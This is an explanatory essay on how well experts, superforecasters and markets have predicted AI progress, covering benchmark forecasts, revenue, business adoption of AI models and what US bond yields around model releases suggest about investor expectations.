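The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, has the longest record. In 2022 it asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions) to forecast AI progress, among other topics. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across that question and three AI tests, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%,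 and superforecasters 9.7%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has already underestimated progress on programming. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so the miss for 2026 amounts to only about three problems. The forecast was equivalent to solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

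The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons is a better test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

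Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI compared 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
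| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected large gains and were nearly right about two of the five tests. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than they expected, and they greatly overestimated public concern. Their biggest mistake was predicting only about half the actual revenue, even though the group was unusually optimistic about AI.

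Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did with clean energy in FRI's 2022 tournament. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that experts are too cautious would have made them less accurate.

Financial analysts look much more accurate, but they usually predict only one quarter ahead. Their average forecast for Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was $66.2 billion, and the result was $68.1 billion, 2.9% higher, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's own guidance was about $3 billion too low. Forecasts with small errors over three months can still be very wrong over the years it takes to build a chip plant.

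### Why forecasters go wrong

People are bad at continuing exponential trends by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated this in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) by showing people a series of growing numbers and asking them to predict a later one. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

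This bias doesn't explain the recent AI forecasts very well, though, because the forecasters understood compounding but chose too low a rate. FRI's experts predicted that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That is roughly the rate METR had measured over the longer term. Had they used METR's newer doubling time of 89 days, they would have predicted about 11 hours. (METR measured that doubling time at 50% reliability, so it may not hold at 80%.) Many of the people who predicted AI revenue assumed that it would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

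Choosing the rate is hard because outsiders work with old information. The survey that Epoch AI analysed put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed only a small part of the error.

Companies' secrecy can affect forecasts of capability more. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Some survey respondents still reasoned from the old 55%. OpenAI must have known about o3's abilities before the announcement, so outsiders were forecasting from a level its staff knew was too low. DeepSeek's cost figure had a similar weakness, because investors couldn't see how much the company had spent on experiments.

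Tests can also stop measuring progress. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems have errors. The median forecast of 88% was therefore close to the highest score anyone could expect. A small rise near that ceiling can mean either that progress has slowed or that few solvable problems are left.

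Official economic statistics give little early warning. National accounts may miss gains when workers finish sooner or produce better text and code at the same price, according to research cited in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Measured productivity can fall at first because companies spend time and money training staff and reorganising work before they benefit, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence against AI in the early years, but an enthusiast could use the same argument to explain away disappointing results indefinitely.

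Simple methods have often been as good as expert judgement. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the program. That result covers 38 questions, many about things that change slowly, so it may not apply to AI. Forecasters would also still have to choose which trend to extend when the long-run rate and the recent rate differ as much as METR's do.

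### When should a company adopt AI?

A company that builds a product around one AI model may find the model outdated within months. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. The leading model usually held first place for only a few months.

Waiting can therefore make sense, but only while the price falls by more than the company would gain from using the system in the meantime. Suppose a company can build an AI system today for $300,000, or in a year for $100,000 because better models will need less engineering. Waiting saves $200,000. If the system would cut costs by $20,000 a month, the company would give up $240,000 of savings by waiting, so it should build now. If the system would cut costs by only $10,000 a month, the company would give up $120,000, so it should wait.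 But it shouldn't wait a second year, because it would give up another $120,000 and the price can fall by at most another $100,000.

The choice is easier when a company can replace the model and keep the rest of the system. OpenRouter gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, so switching can take little work. Staff training, organised data and tests of the system's answers should remain useful with a newer model.

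The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Demirer and colleagues, who cite this estimate, say earlier research on how companies use AI relied almost entirely on surveys, so they also examined what companies bought through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. More than half of the companies used only one model in any given month. Most of those that used several still gave over 90% of their work to one, which looks more like trying out alternatives than constantly choosing the best model for each job.

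Companies also pass up apparent savings. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet they made up only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Buyers may be slow to notice cheaper models, or may value privacy, support and a familiar brand. The tests may also miss differences in quality. The data don't show which of these explanations apply, so the low share of open models doesn't prove that companies have failed to keep up.

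Many companies don't need the newest AI. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, the capability score was about 0.6, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Programmers and lawyers switched to new models quickly, but people using AI for marketing or trivia often stayed with older ones. For those users, progress at the frontier matters mainly because it makes adequate models cheaper.

### Could slow adopters be right?

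Slow adoption may simply reflect AI's limited usefulness at work, which high test scores can exaggerate. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged the code. A manager who ignored the test scores and waited to adopt AI would have had a good reason.

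A less pessimistic explanation is that companies lack the right software. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later article quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, write that the applications needed to turn models into usable products are still at an early stage in most industries. If so, adoption should speed up as those products arrive, though better applications will help much less if the problem is AI itself. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is evidence that some customers already find AI useful, but not of how much they gain.

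### What bond yields reveal about investors' beliefs

Financial markets offer another test, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future. Government bonds are more informative than shares, because a share price can rise when investors expect one company to earn more, even if they expect nothing unusual for the economy.

In a standard economic model, ignoring uncertainty, the real interest rate is roughly:

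r = ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome in which money no longer matters, g is expected growth in consumption per year, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer, or who expect human extinction, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. With a γ of 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would raise real interest rates by 16 percentage points. Greater uncertainty lowers rates, because cautious people save more.

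In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested how US bond yields move when companies release new AI models. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner than before. The pattern was not due to just one, two or three releases.

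The simple model implies that investors responded to an average AI release by lowering either their expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because γ is 2. In a post about the earlier version of the study, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025) answered the question in its title with "No".

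But yields can fall for other reasons, even when investors expect AI to raise growth:

- The gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds.
- Households that own few shares may expect to lose from AI and save more as a precaution.
- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron propose this explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

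Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to new model releases. Even this conclusion assumes that other news didn't systematically coincide with the releases, although the result largely held when they checked for economic announcements and market volatility.

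Whether a model is open or closed seems to matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on their study and finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it is hard to explain if every fall in yields reflects doubt about AI.

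Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Wachter and Wachter based on technology companies' spending on data centres instead of bond yields. It concludes that spending on this scale, together with the industry's forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, with great uncertainty. Technology companies may be more optimistic than bond investors.
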